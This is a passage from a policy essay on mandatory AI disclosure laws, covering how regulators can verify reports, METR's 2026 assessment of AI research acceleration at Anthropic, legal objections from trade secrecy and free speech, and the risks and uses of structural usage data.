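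Penalties don't detect false reports, but they deter them if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what the firm gains. If hiding a dominant position is worth $50 million to a host and the authority catches one false report in five, the fine must be more than $250 million to deter this. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Penalties can also encourage boilerplate, since a company's lawyers can reduce the risk of a fine by making the report vaguer.

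Outside data are the cheapest check, because the authority does not have to enter the company at all. It could make these comparisons:

- **Cloud bills.** If a developer reports 20,000 chips in use and its hosts report renting it 35,000, one side has made a mistake or uses another definition.
- **Chip sales.** Chipmakers know roughly how many chips each large customer has bought. If each chip could process 100 million tokens a day, a host with 10,000 chips could process up to a trillion. A host that reported a tenth of that would have to explain whether the other chips were idle, in use for research or missing from the count.
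- **Customer surveys.** Suppose a host reports that its models serve 30 per cent of a large country's hospitals, but a random survey of 100 hospitals finds 45 that use them. Chance would produce so large a gap only about once in 1,000 surveys.

Hospitals often do not know which model they use, so the survey should ask for the product's name, and the model should be identified from the application providers' returns. None of these comparisons would detect small errors. They also fail if both sides copy their figures from the same source, such as an invoice from the host.

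Companies write boilerplate mainly because the questions allow it. They can answer a request for "material risks from reliance on suppliers" with a vague paragraph, but they have to give specific facts when asked for their three largest suppliers and the date of their last switching test. Where a law requires prose, the authority can use software to compare each passage with the company's previous report and with its competitors' reports. It should follow up on any passage that has not changed in three years or that six firms share. These checks will become more useful if companies let AI write the passages, a concern that Jaworski and Sutton note in earlier research.

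### California's choices

California will be the first American state to find out how well such checks work. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* identifies three early decisions that will shape for years how the state manages AI risks: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

A framework has to be specific for anyone to check whether the developer has followed it. A promise to "test models thoroughly" is too vague for anyone to show that it was broken, unlike a promise to have every new model evaluated by outsiders at least 30 days before release. But developers write their own frameworks, so if a state strictly enforces exact promises, they may make fewer of them. California could avoid this by setting a minimum level of detail for all developers.

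An agency that receives hundreds of incident reports has to decide which ones to investigate, and it will probably start with the most severe. But structural risks may appear as a pattern in minor reports, such as ten small failures at ten companies that use the same model. The agency would notice the pattern only if it recorded the model involved in each incident in a searchable form and looked for repeats.

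*Trust but Verify* also urges California to strengthen its supply of evaluators and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Good evaluators are scarce, and the people who understand these systems move between the bodies that write the rules, the agencies that enforce them and the companies that must obey them. Since contributing to the report, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A state that wants independent checks will need to set rules on conflicts of interest and pay salaries that can compete with those of developers.

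### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tested Anthropic's reporting by examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before, with less access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR considered weak because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another section, from the August report, using only the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it redacted nothing.

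The autumn assessment went much further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their own conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

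METR's team saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the team had no direct access to the unreleased models and had not asked for any. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but nearly all of its evidence came from the company it was assessing.

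#### The estimate

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times the old rate or as high as 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about the method. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of difficulty among the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

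The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than its rivals do. A regulator with the same data from every developer could investigate which explanation is right, but METR had only one company's records.

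Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at released models could have seen a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. Including unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible and raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. A disclosure law that dates each model from when it goes on sale would miss this difference. The law should also require developers to report the date on which most of their staff could first use each model.

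METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. Other factors, such as hiring, probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the findings may not apply to complex work without clear answers.

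In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls very little weight. The number is not absurd, however, because faster staff do not speed up the whole company equally. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out how the two figures could fit together:

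1. A model's abilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
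3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, which raises the necessary speed-up to perhaps ten times.

Each step of the calculation relies on a rough assumption, so the match with the polls only weakly supports either number. The calculation is more useful as a warning to anyone drafting a disclosure form. Two developers in the same position could truthfully answer 12 and 2 to the question "How much faster has AI made your research?"

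#### What the August report left out

In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

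The difference mattered because a doubling is the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy. By Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it told them that it had, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

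The August statement was not clearly false, since the central estimate was below two. But it understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was of it. An auditor who checked only whether the statement matched the central estimate would have passed it. A law could prevent this kind of omission by requiring developers to give the estimate and its range whenever they say they are below a threshold. Later summaries may still omit the range. AP (2026), for example, summarised METR's finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

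#### The redactions

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted what the evaluators call "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Disclosing the redactions is much better than leaving them unmarked, but the missing material includes METR's grounds for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and its analysis of what might slow it down.

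Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled every question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

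One assessment of one company cannot show how often developers understate such figures. Anthropic also invited the evaluators in, and a developer with more to hide could decline to do so. But the case shows that a developer which publishes more than most can still give a misleading impression through its choice of words, and that METR could detect this only because it had read the private version. A disclosure law should therefore require developers to send that version to the authority, with every difference from the public one marked. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to obtain Anthropic's evidence by subpoena, but a standing duty to disclose would be more reliable. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that rivals could learn from the details. That would not prevent it from giving the details to officials who have to keep them confidential.

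## Firms' objections on secrecy, free speech, cost and security

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence partly because rivals could learn from it, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has taken a similar objection to court. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, a 2024 law that makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. The company, now called SpaceXAI, argues that the law takes its property, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. The courts' rulings will affect any American law that makes developers disclose who uses their models or how much, although AB 2013 does not require this.

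### Trade secrets

xAI says that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes a later filing, which says that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap". Firms could say the same about structural data. If a host reported 140 hospitals as customers but only three courts, a rival would know where to send its sales staff.

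The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. A trade secret can count as property, and publishing it can destroy its value. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a pesticide maker objected to the Environmental Protection Agency disclosing data that the company had submitted to register its products. The Supreme Court's answer depended on what the law said when Monsanto handed the data over:

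- **Before 1972** the law did not mention disclosure. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy, so disclosing the data was not a taking.
- **From 1972 to 1978** the law promised to keep trade secrets confidential, so disclosing them could be a taking.
- **After 1978** the law allowed the agency to disclose health, safety and environmental data. Monsanto knew this and could have chosen not to sell in the United States, so disclosure was not a taking.

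A legislature therefore has a good deal of freedom to publish data if it announces this before collecting them.

Drugmakers recently challenged a state law on similar grounds. Since 2018 Oregon has made them report prices, revenue, costs and profits for expensive drugs whose prices rise by 10 per cent or more in a year. The state publishes most of this, but it can publish trade secrets only if the public interest requires it. PhRMA, the drugmakers' trade association, argued that every publication of a trade secret under this rule would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and seven other western states, rejected that argument in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

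All three judges agreed on this point. The majority reasoned that drugmakers work in a closely regulated industry, that Oregon had long allowed disclosure of trade secrets in the public interest, and that the state might publish only part of a secret and leave much of its value intact. But PhRMA had challenged the exception as a whole, before Oregon had ever used it, so a company could still win a case about one particular disclosure.

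AI developers could argue that they had less reason to expect such rules, because their industry has no comparable history of regulation. They could also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could not make farmers give up part of their raisin crop as a condition of selling the rest. Selling software may look more like selling raisins than selling pesticides. Developers have a stronger claim if a law applies retroactively. California passed AB 2013 in September 2024, but it covers systems released since January 2022, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that developers of the older systems had no warning. A reporting law can avoid this problem by covering only periods after its passage.

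xAI has made little progress with its property claim so far. In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without going to court, so xAI would have to explain why its own position is different.

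Oregon's definition of a trade secret is a rough guide to which structural data would qualify. Under that definition, the information must be known only to certain people in an organisation, have commercial value and give its user an advantage over competitors who lack it.

| Data | Likely to qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outages and withdrawals of models | No | Customers already know about them |
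| Customers and volume of use by industry and region | Often | Rivals could see which markets to enter |
| Negotiated prices and contract terms | Usually | Rivals could undercut or match them |
| Chips in use, and the share used for research | Often | Rivals could estimate when the next model is due |
| The model behind a product | Sometimes | Some application providers advertise it and others hide it |
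| Totals for a whole market | No, if enough firms contribute | Nobody can work out one firm's figure |

Data on usage by sector would often qualify as a trade secret. The property objection is strong against publishing such data but weak against giving them to an agency that must protect them, because the secret keeps its value as long as competitors do not know it.

Firms can also claim trade secrecy too freely. By May 2020, drugmakers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, more than four per report. By December 2023, the number of claims had passed 10,500. The state had not published any of the information they covered by the time of the 2025 ruling. If an AI law let each firm mark its own figures as secret, the public might see almost nothing, so the statute should list what will be made public.

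### Free speech

The First Amendment limits laws that make a company publish information, because they regulate the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that American courts use.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate what someone says, unless a weaker test applies | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
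| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law may survive |
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial statements in commercial speech | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law usually survives |

*Zauderer* (1985) concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. For years courts applied the lenient test from that case to most factual disclosures by businesses. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in pregnancy centres, because the notices concerned abortion, which is controversial. Companies now argue that many other subjects are controversial. In 2019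 the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about mobile phone radiation, but courts have since struck down warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about whether it causes cancer.

Developers' best precedents for a free speech objection are two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies take positions on fiercely disputed political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their products might harm children. In *AI Model Facts*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that many AI disclosure proposals are unconstitutional for the same reason, because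 they require developers to speculate about future risks or bias.

The free speech objection is a serious argument against parts of the current state laws, which require developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk. It is much weaker against requirements to report most structural data, such as a host's report that it has 140 hospital customers, because these disclosures state facts rather than opinions.

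#### The latest ruling on AB 2013

AB 2013 lists 12 topics for the summaries, including the data's sources and approximate size, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal information. In March 2026, Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* mostly for misleading advertising. He warned that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later.

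xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The judges may decide only whether to suspend the law for now and leave the constitutional questions for later.

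A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief against xAI, is quoted in the article and expects California to win. But he points out that lawsuits are expensive and could make disclosure laws start and stop unpredictably, so xAI could weaken such laws without winning. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, sides with California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that the public needs the information to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

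#### Confidential numbers and published opinions

The Oregon ruling is the best guide to whether courts treat reports to an agency differently from direct statements to the public. The majority noted that companies must already report executive pay to the securities regulator and harm from medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration. It found "several compelling reasons" not to presume that strict scrutiny applies to such reports, unless a firm has to make a political or ideological statement.

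It relied partly on *Riley* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised had reached charities. The Supreme Court added that the state could collect and publish the same figures itself. By that reasoning, an agency that publishes hospital figures from a host's report burdens the host less than a law that makes the host print them in its advertisements.

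The Ninth Circuit left the question open, however, upholding Oregon's law on the narrower ground that the reports were commercial speech and passed intermediate scrutiny. Confidentiality is not a complete defence either, since the NetChoice court applied strict scrutiny even though California argued that the reports would go only to the government. The content of a required report matters more than its audience. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on free speech in the Oregon case, objected to making drugmakers explain their price increases but accepted a duty to report each drug's total sales revenue.

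That is encouraging for requirements to report figures on sales and customers, but a requirement to report figures on research automation would be harder to defend. The court treated Oregon's reports as commercial speech because they covered particular products and helped buyers to bargain. Data on outages could similarly help a hospital choose a supplier, but the share of a developer's research computing that runs autonomous AI work does not describe any product on sale. If courts applied strict scrutiny to all compulsory reports that were not commercial speech, a government might have to show that it had a compelling need for this figure and no less burdensome way to get it.

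To reduce the risk, Sokhansanj and Arnold advise drafters to ask for facts instead of judgements, connect the facts to products where possible, and avoid making firms adopt the government's view of a disputed subject. For example, a law could require a developer to report how many hospitals use its model, but not whether its market position endangers patients. The law should also state that if a court strikes down one requirement, the others remain in force.

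The Supreme Court may change these rules. PhRMA asked it to review the Oregon decision, and in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether to take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). xAI filed a supporting brief, according to the Supreme Court's docket (*Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day*, 2026). PhRMA (2026) objects that the Ninth Circuit accepted correcting "information asymmetries" as a sufficient reason for the law. California's report on frontier AI gives the same reason for reporting harms from AI, so a decision for the drugmakers could weaken the case for AI reporting too.

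### Cost and small firms

Perault also argues that disclosure laws favour large companies. Because the laws punish inaccurate or incomplete reports, firms have to spend heavily on avoiding errors. A large platform may employ thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may have none and would have to take staff away from its product. If each state requires different disclosures, the start-up has to repeat much of the work. Perault concludes that such laws would make AI markets more concentrated. If so, a disclosure law on structural risks could worsen the concentration it is meant to reveal.

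Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in this argument because it invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from lighter rules. It also invests in larger developers, including xAI. The argument may still be right, since the fixed cost of preparing a report takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If quarterly reports cost $200,000 a year to prepare, they would take 0.04 per cent of revenue for a developer with annual sales of $500 million, but 10 per cent for a start-up with sales of $2 million.

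Perault does not estimate the cost. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the planned AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4 per cent, to the cost of supplying a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. That estimate covered much more than reporting, including data quality and human oversight, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a quarterly customer count. A host could count its customers at little cost, but an application provider that has never tested a switch to another model would need to pay engineers to do it. The law could lower firms' costs by accepting estimates where exact figures are expensive and by letting firms correct honest mistakes without a penalty.

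Size thresholds are the usual answer to Perault's objection. Most duties in the three state safety laws apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so those laws largely avoid it. AB 2013 has no size threshold and covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies an AI system for public use, so his objection to that law is much stronger.

Thresholds have their own drawbacks. Suppose application providers have to report only if they serve at least 20 hospitals. If twelve small companies each served 15 and all used the same model, 180 of a country's 200 hospitals would depend on that model, yet none of the companies would have to report. A firm with 19 hospital customers would also have a reason to turn away the next one, or to sell to it through a second company.

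The yearly question for firms below the threshold, suggested earlier, would solve most of this if it also covered which model each firm's main product uses. Most start-ups could answer within an hour, and the authority could then ask the host about any model that appeared often in the answers.

Perault instead proposes a short fact sheet called "AI Model Facts". Developers of base models, on which other companies build products, would publish facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, where the company is headquartered and results on standard tests. The sheet would be cheap to produce but would reveal nothing about market shares or dependence. Perault would exempt companies that build on someone else's model, because they may not know how it was trained, and would ask them only for facts they do know. An application provider knows which model it uses, so this principle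 would still allow asking which one, the most useful question about dependence.

### Security, privacy and contracts

Usage data can be dangerous even if they include no customer conversations. A hostile state that knew which hospitals and banks rely on which host could see where one attack would do the most damage. If it also knew how much spare capacity the hosts had, it could attack when customers had nowhere else to go. A criminal gang could use records of switching tests to find a supplier that needed six months to recover, and demand a larger ransom from it. A competitor would learn most from figures on chips and research computing, which might show that a new model was close.

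Usage data can reveal sensitive information even after names are removed. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' combined exercise routes. Two months later people noticed the outlines of military bases on it, because soldiers had jogged around them. A sudden rise in AI use in a remote region could similarly reveal a military operation or a secret research project.

Hackers can steal information that a regulator is legally required to keep confidential. In 2016 they broke into the US securities regulator's filing system, and traders used unpublished company results from it to make more than $4 million. In 2024 intruders broke into a system where the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, kept chemical plants' assessments of their own weaknesses, though the agency found no evidence that they had copied the data. A national list of hospitals' dependence on AI would be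 a similar target.

The authority can limit the damage from a breach by collecting less. To calculate concentration, it needs the number of hospitals that use each model, but not their names or the addresses of the servers. It could store the results of switching tests separately from data on spare capacity, so that an intruder who broke into one system would not get both. It could also exempt military and intelligence customers from reporting by region. Some of the information is already public, because many application providers advertise their suppliers.

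The security objection is partly valid, because an authority preparing for an outage needs a list of the services that would fail together, and an attacker could use that list too. The authority should collect the list only if it can protect it, and should publish the share of a sector that relies on one model without naming the model or host.

Customers may also object to the reports. A law firm may not want anyone to know that its use of AI doubled just before a client announced a merger. Grouping customers broadly and delaying the reports would hide most such patterns, and officials would see only totals, not conversations. Very small customers need more care, because a count for psychiatry in a town with one psychiatrist describes one person.

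Developers may have promised their customers not to share even totals, but this objection is stronger against voluntary reporting than against a legal duty, because business contracts commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. To remove any doubt, a statute should state that a firm does not break its contract by reporting. It could also require firms to warn customers about the reporting, since some may prefer to buy elsewhere if a government will see even anonymous figures.

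### Collusion

After Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual companies' concrete prices in 1993, average prices for the published grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, according to *Government‐Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997). Each region had only a few producers, which competed by giving some customers secret discounts. Albæk and colleagues explain that the authority took these discounts as a sign of weak competition, so it regularly published the list prices and discounts of five to seven firms for two grades of concrete in three regions.

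Publication probably removed the reason to offer discounts. Suppose three firms each charge 100, and one secretly offers a large customer 90. It may win the customer before its rivals find out. If the discount is published, its rivals will match it, and the firm will earn 90 instead of 100 from its own customers without winning new ones. Each firm can foresee this, so none cuts its price, and they don't have to meet or agree on anything for this to happen.

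Albæk and colleagues found that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. Still, one case cannot show that publishing prices always raises them. Concrete also suits this kind of coordination unusually well, because one firm's concrete is much like another's and is hard to transport far. AI models differ in quality and change every few months, which makes it harder for developers to settle on a common price.

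But the most capable models come from a handful of developers, which negotiate discounts with large customers just as the Danish firms did. The authority should therefore not publish what individual customers pay. It should also be careful with contract dates, which could help developers compete for each other's customers or agree not to. Totals are safer if they combine enough firms, and publishing figures after a long delay makes it harder for a developer to detect and punish a rival's discount.

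This secrecy makes it harder for buyers to bargain. Oregon publishes drug prices for that reason, and a hospital could negotiate better if it knew what others paid for the same AI product. The Danish authority was also trying to strengthen competition, but the effect of publishing prices depends on whether buyers or sellers make better use of them. In a market with many buyers and few sellers, that may well be the sellers. A public authority could still use the confidential figures to warn a hospital that it was paying far more than average.

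### Conflicting state rules and competition with China

Perault warns of a "50-state patchwork", and the White House makes a similar argument. In his December 2025 executive order, Trump said that 50 separate sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that the United States is in a race with its adversaries. He told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by compelling AI companies to disclose information. But he also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws, so the White House did not oppose all compulsory disclosure.

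The three state laws on safety reports are very similar, which weakens the objection that firms face a patchwork of rules. Rules for structural reporting could differ more, because no state has yet set the definitions. If California counted every open account as a customer and New York counted only active ones, a host would have to run two sets of calculations and nobody could add up the results. Markets and shared outages also cross state borders, so a federal form would be better than state ones. Until Congress requires one, states could agree to use the same form.

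Firms may object that American developers would spend time and money on reports while Chinese developers got ahead. Reporting a customer count is unlikely to slow a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, and unlike a licence, a report does not delay a model's release. China also requires its developers to register public-facing generative AI services with its internet regulator, though largely to control content. The greater danger is that a Chinese developer might obtain research figures from an American agency, which is a reason to collect few such figures and protect them well.

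Reporting could also help the United States compete. Many American companies use Chinese open-weight models, often through American hosts. If those hosts reported usage by model and industry, the government could see whether banks or power companies depended on a Chinese model. It cannot learn this from reports that cover only American developers.

### Which disclosure laws firms have supported

Not all developers oppose disclosure. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature passed it. OpenAI opposed the state's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but has since supported California's bills on AI auditors and argued for mandatory public reporting on research automation. Musk supported SB 1047, but his company xAI sued over AB 2013 in 2025. According to Popular AI, xAI has still published a summary of its training data, in broad categories such as public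 internet data and third-party material.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also funded Leading the Future, a political group that favours lighter regulation. In November 2025 the group chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. A company's public support for a disclosure law therefore does not rule out that its leaders or investors are funding opposition to such laws.

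The laws that developers have supported mostly concern safety, and they often require what the leading developers already publish. Anthropic had a public safety policy for two years before it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little change from it and put more pressure on rivals that had published less. Developers have shown much less support for structural reporting. The jobs bill that OpenAI supports would collect usage data, but only from companies that volunteer. Compulsory reports on sales, exclusive contracts and customers' ability to switch would give officials evidence they could use against the largest firms, so a legislature should expect more resistance to these reports than it met over safety laws.

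## Acting on the reports, and whether disclosure works

A disclosure law that overcomes these objections will produce regular reports, but they will reduce risk only if officials act on them. Someone has to analyse the figures and decide which are worrying, and officials need the legal power to respond.

### From a report to a decision

Suppose a country has 80 centres of about the same size that answer emergency calls for ambulances. They all use software that listens to each call and ranks its urgency, and this software runs on several different models. Hosts and application providers file the sample form described earlier. In one quarter, the application providers' reports show that the number of centres relying on model 1 has risen from 36 to 42, just over half.

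Statisticians at the agency that receives the reports have to check the figure before anyone acts on it. The hosts' reports show only 38 centres on model 1, which is less than half. The other four may be buying through a reseller that the hosts listed as a software company. A few phone calls could settle this if the law lets the agency question both sides.

Once the statisticians confirm the figure, they pass it to the regulator for emergency services. Nothing special happens at 50 per cent, so crossing that line should lead to a review, not a penalty. To find out whether the centres could manage without the model, the reviewers have to join the usage data to staffing records.

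At its busiest, each centre takes 60 calls an hour. Each call takes a handler four minutes with the software and six without it, so the centre needs four handlers normally and six during an outage. A few years ago each centre had seven handlers on duty and could have coped. It now has five, who could take only 50 calls an hour during an outage, so the queue would grow by ten callers every hour. Nobody could see this from the model's market share or the staffing records alone.

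The government could then use several kinds of power:

| Power | What officials have to show | What they could do here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience rules | The service is critical and could not cope without the model | Make centres rehearse an outage and keep extra staff or a second model ready | Many sectors have no regulator with these powers |
| Public purchasing | Little, if they follow the usual rules on fair tenders | Require a tested backup in new contracts, or buy products that run on different models | It takes effect only as old contracts expire |
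| Competition law | Usually that a dominant firm has abused its position, or that a merger would reduce competition | End an exclusive contract or block a takeover | A large market share is legal in itself |
| Labour policy | Jobs are disappearing in particular places or occupations | Pay for retraining, or keep former handlers on call | The centres still rely on the same model |

Resilience rules would help soonest, because a centre can rehearse an outage within weeks. Purchasing can change the market itself. There is a precedent in US law, which makes it policy to keep at least two families of rockets able to launch national security satellites, even though a single supplier might be cheaper.

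Competition law is harder to use. Since the *AKZO* case in 1991, EU courts have treated a market share of 50 per cent or more as evidence of dominance, except in unusual circumstances. But dominance is legal, so the authority would still have to prove an abuse, such as a contract that penalised centres for trying another model.

The regulator could also ignore the finding, so the law could give it 60 days to publish a plan or explain why it has none. The US transport secretary already has 90 days to reply in writing to recommendations from the board that investigates air crashes.

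### What disclosure has done in other industries

Most research on whether disclosure works concerns laws that put pressure on firms by making their figures public. In 2013 the UK began to require listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. If British companies had cut their emissions by 12 per cent and the others by 4 per cent, the estimated effect of the law would have been a cut of 8 percentage points.

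The actual estimate was also about 8 per cent, with no significant change in the companies' gross margins. The study is fairly strong because its data came from the EU's carbon trading system, which had outside verifiers check each site's emissions before and after the law. The exact size of the effect is less certain. Downar and colleagues estimated 14 to 18 per cent in a 2020 draft, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019) estimated about 16 per cent in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*. Tomar (2023) found that emissions fell 7.9 per cent at American industrial sites after a similar programme began, apparently because managers compared their sites with others.

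The British law revealed little new information. Anyone could already look up the emissions of a particular power station or steelworks, but had to work out which company owned it. Adding up the figures for each company seems to have been enough to change behaviour. This is encouraging for AI disclosure, because information about which products run on which model is similarly scattered.

However, Downar and colleagues point out that managers need both the ability and the motive to improve the figure they publish. Customers and investors may reward a company for cutting its emissions, but a developer whose model serves half the country's ambulance centres does not want to reduce that share and may well advertise it. Publicity would probably work better on the centres, since they can arrange a backup and would be embarrassed to have none.

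The US Toxics Release Inventory has a more mixed record. Congress created it after the chemical plant disaster in Bhopal, India, and it makes factories disclose their toxic emissions every year, as The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* explains. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, but governments were also tightening other pollution rules at the same time. The economist Linda Bui matched the inventory to census data on individual oil refineries and found that they had become much cleaner, but largely as a side effect of ordinary limits on other pollutants, so disclosure may have helped but was not the only cause.

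The inventory also measures the wrong thing for some purposes. *Information Disclosure Policy*, by Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, examined states that selected and republished the data for their own factories. Factories there released fewer pounds of chemicals, but the risk to people's health hardly changed, possibly because a pound of a mild chemical counts the same as a pound of a deadly one. A law that made public only the number of AI outages would have a similar flaw, because a host would look better for preventing ten one-minute failures than one that lasted all day.

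Published figures can also do harm. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick patients were, but surgeons could see signs of poor health that the adjustment missed. Early studies found that fewer bypass patients died after the reports came out.

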